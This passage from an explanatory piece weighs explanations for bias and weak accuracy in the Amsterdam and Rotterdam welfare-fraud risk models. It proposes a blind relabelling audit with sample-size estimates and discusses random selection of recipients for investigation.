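| Its first version wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people | Caseworkers' choice of whom to investigate | Officials misjudged more non-Dutch cases |
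| The bias reversed in the pilot | Reweighting, chance or different applicants | Staff judged flagged applications inconsistently |
| Rotterdam's model gave young people high scores | Too few young people in the training data | Investigators recorded young people's honest mistakes as fraud |
| Rotterdam's model barely beat random selection | The inputs may say little about who breaks the rules | One label covered fraud and honest mistakes |

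The threshold is the best-supported explanation in the table, because the base rates alone predict a large rise in flags. The other explanations are hard to tell apart without knowing how often the labels were wrong.

Amsterdam could estimate that with a modest audit. From the 3,400 past investigations, reviewers could reread 200 with each label, without seeing the original labels. If they disagreed with a tenth of each set, the margin of error for each rate would be about four percentage points. To compare Dutch and non-Dutch people with the same precision, the city would need about 200 cases with each label from each group, or 800 in total. As in the loan audit, the reviewers would first need a written definition of the label.

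Rotterdam would need a separate code for honest mistakes. It also has a better source of new cases. In 2023, Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, said that Rotterdam was randomly choosing which recipients to investigate. At the 21% rate, 790 of every 1,000 people investigated would have done nothing wrong, about 105 more than with the old model. But random selection gives the city outcomes for all kinds of recipients, including those the model would never have selected.
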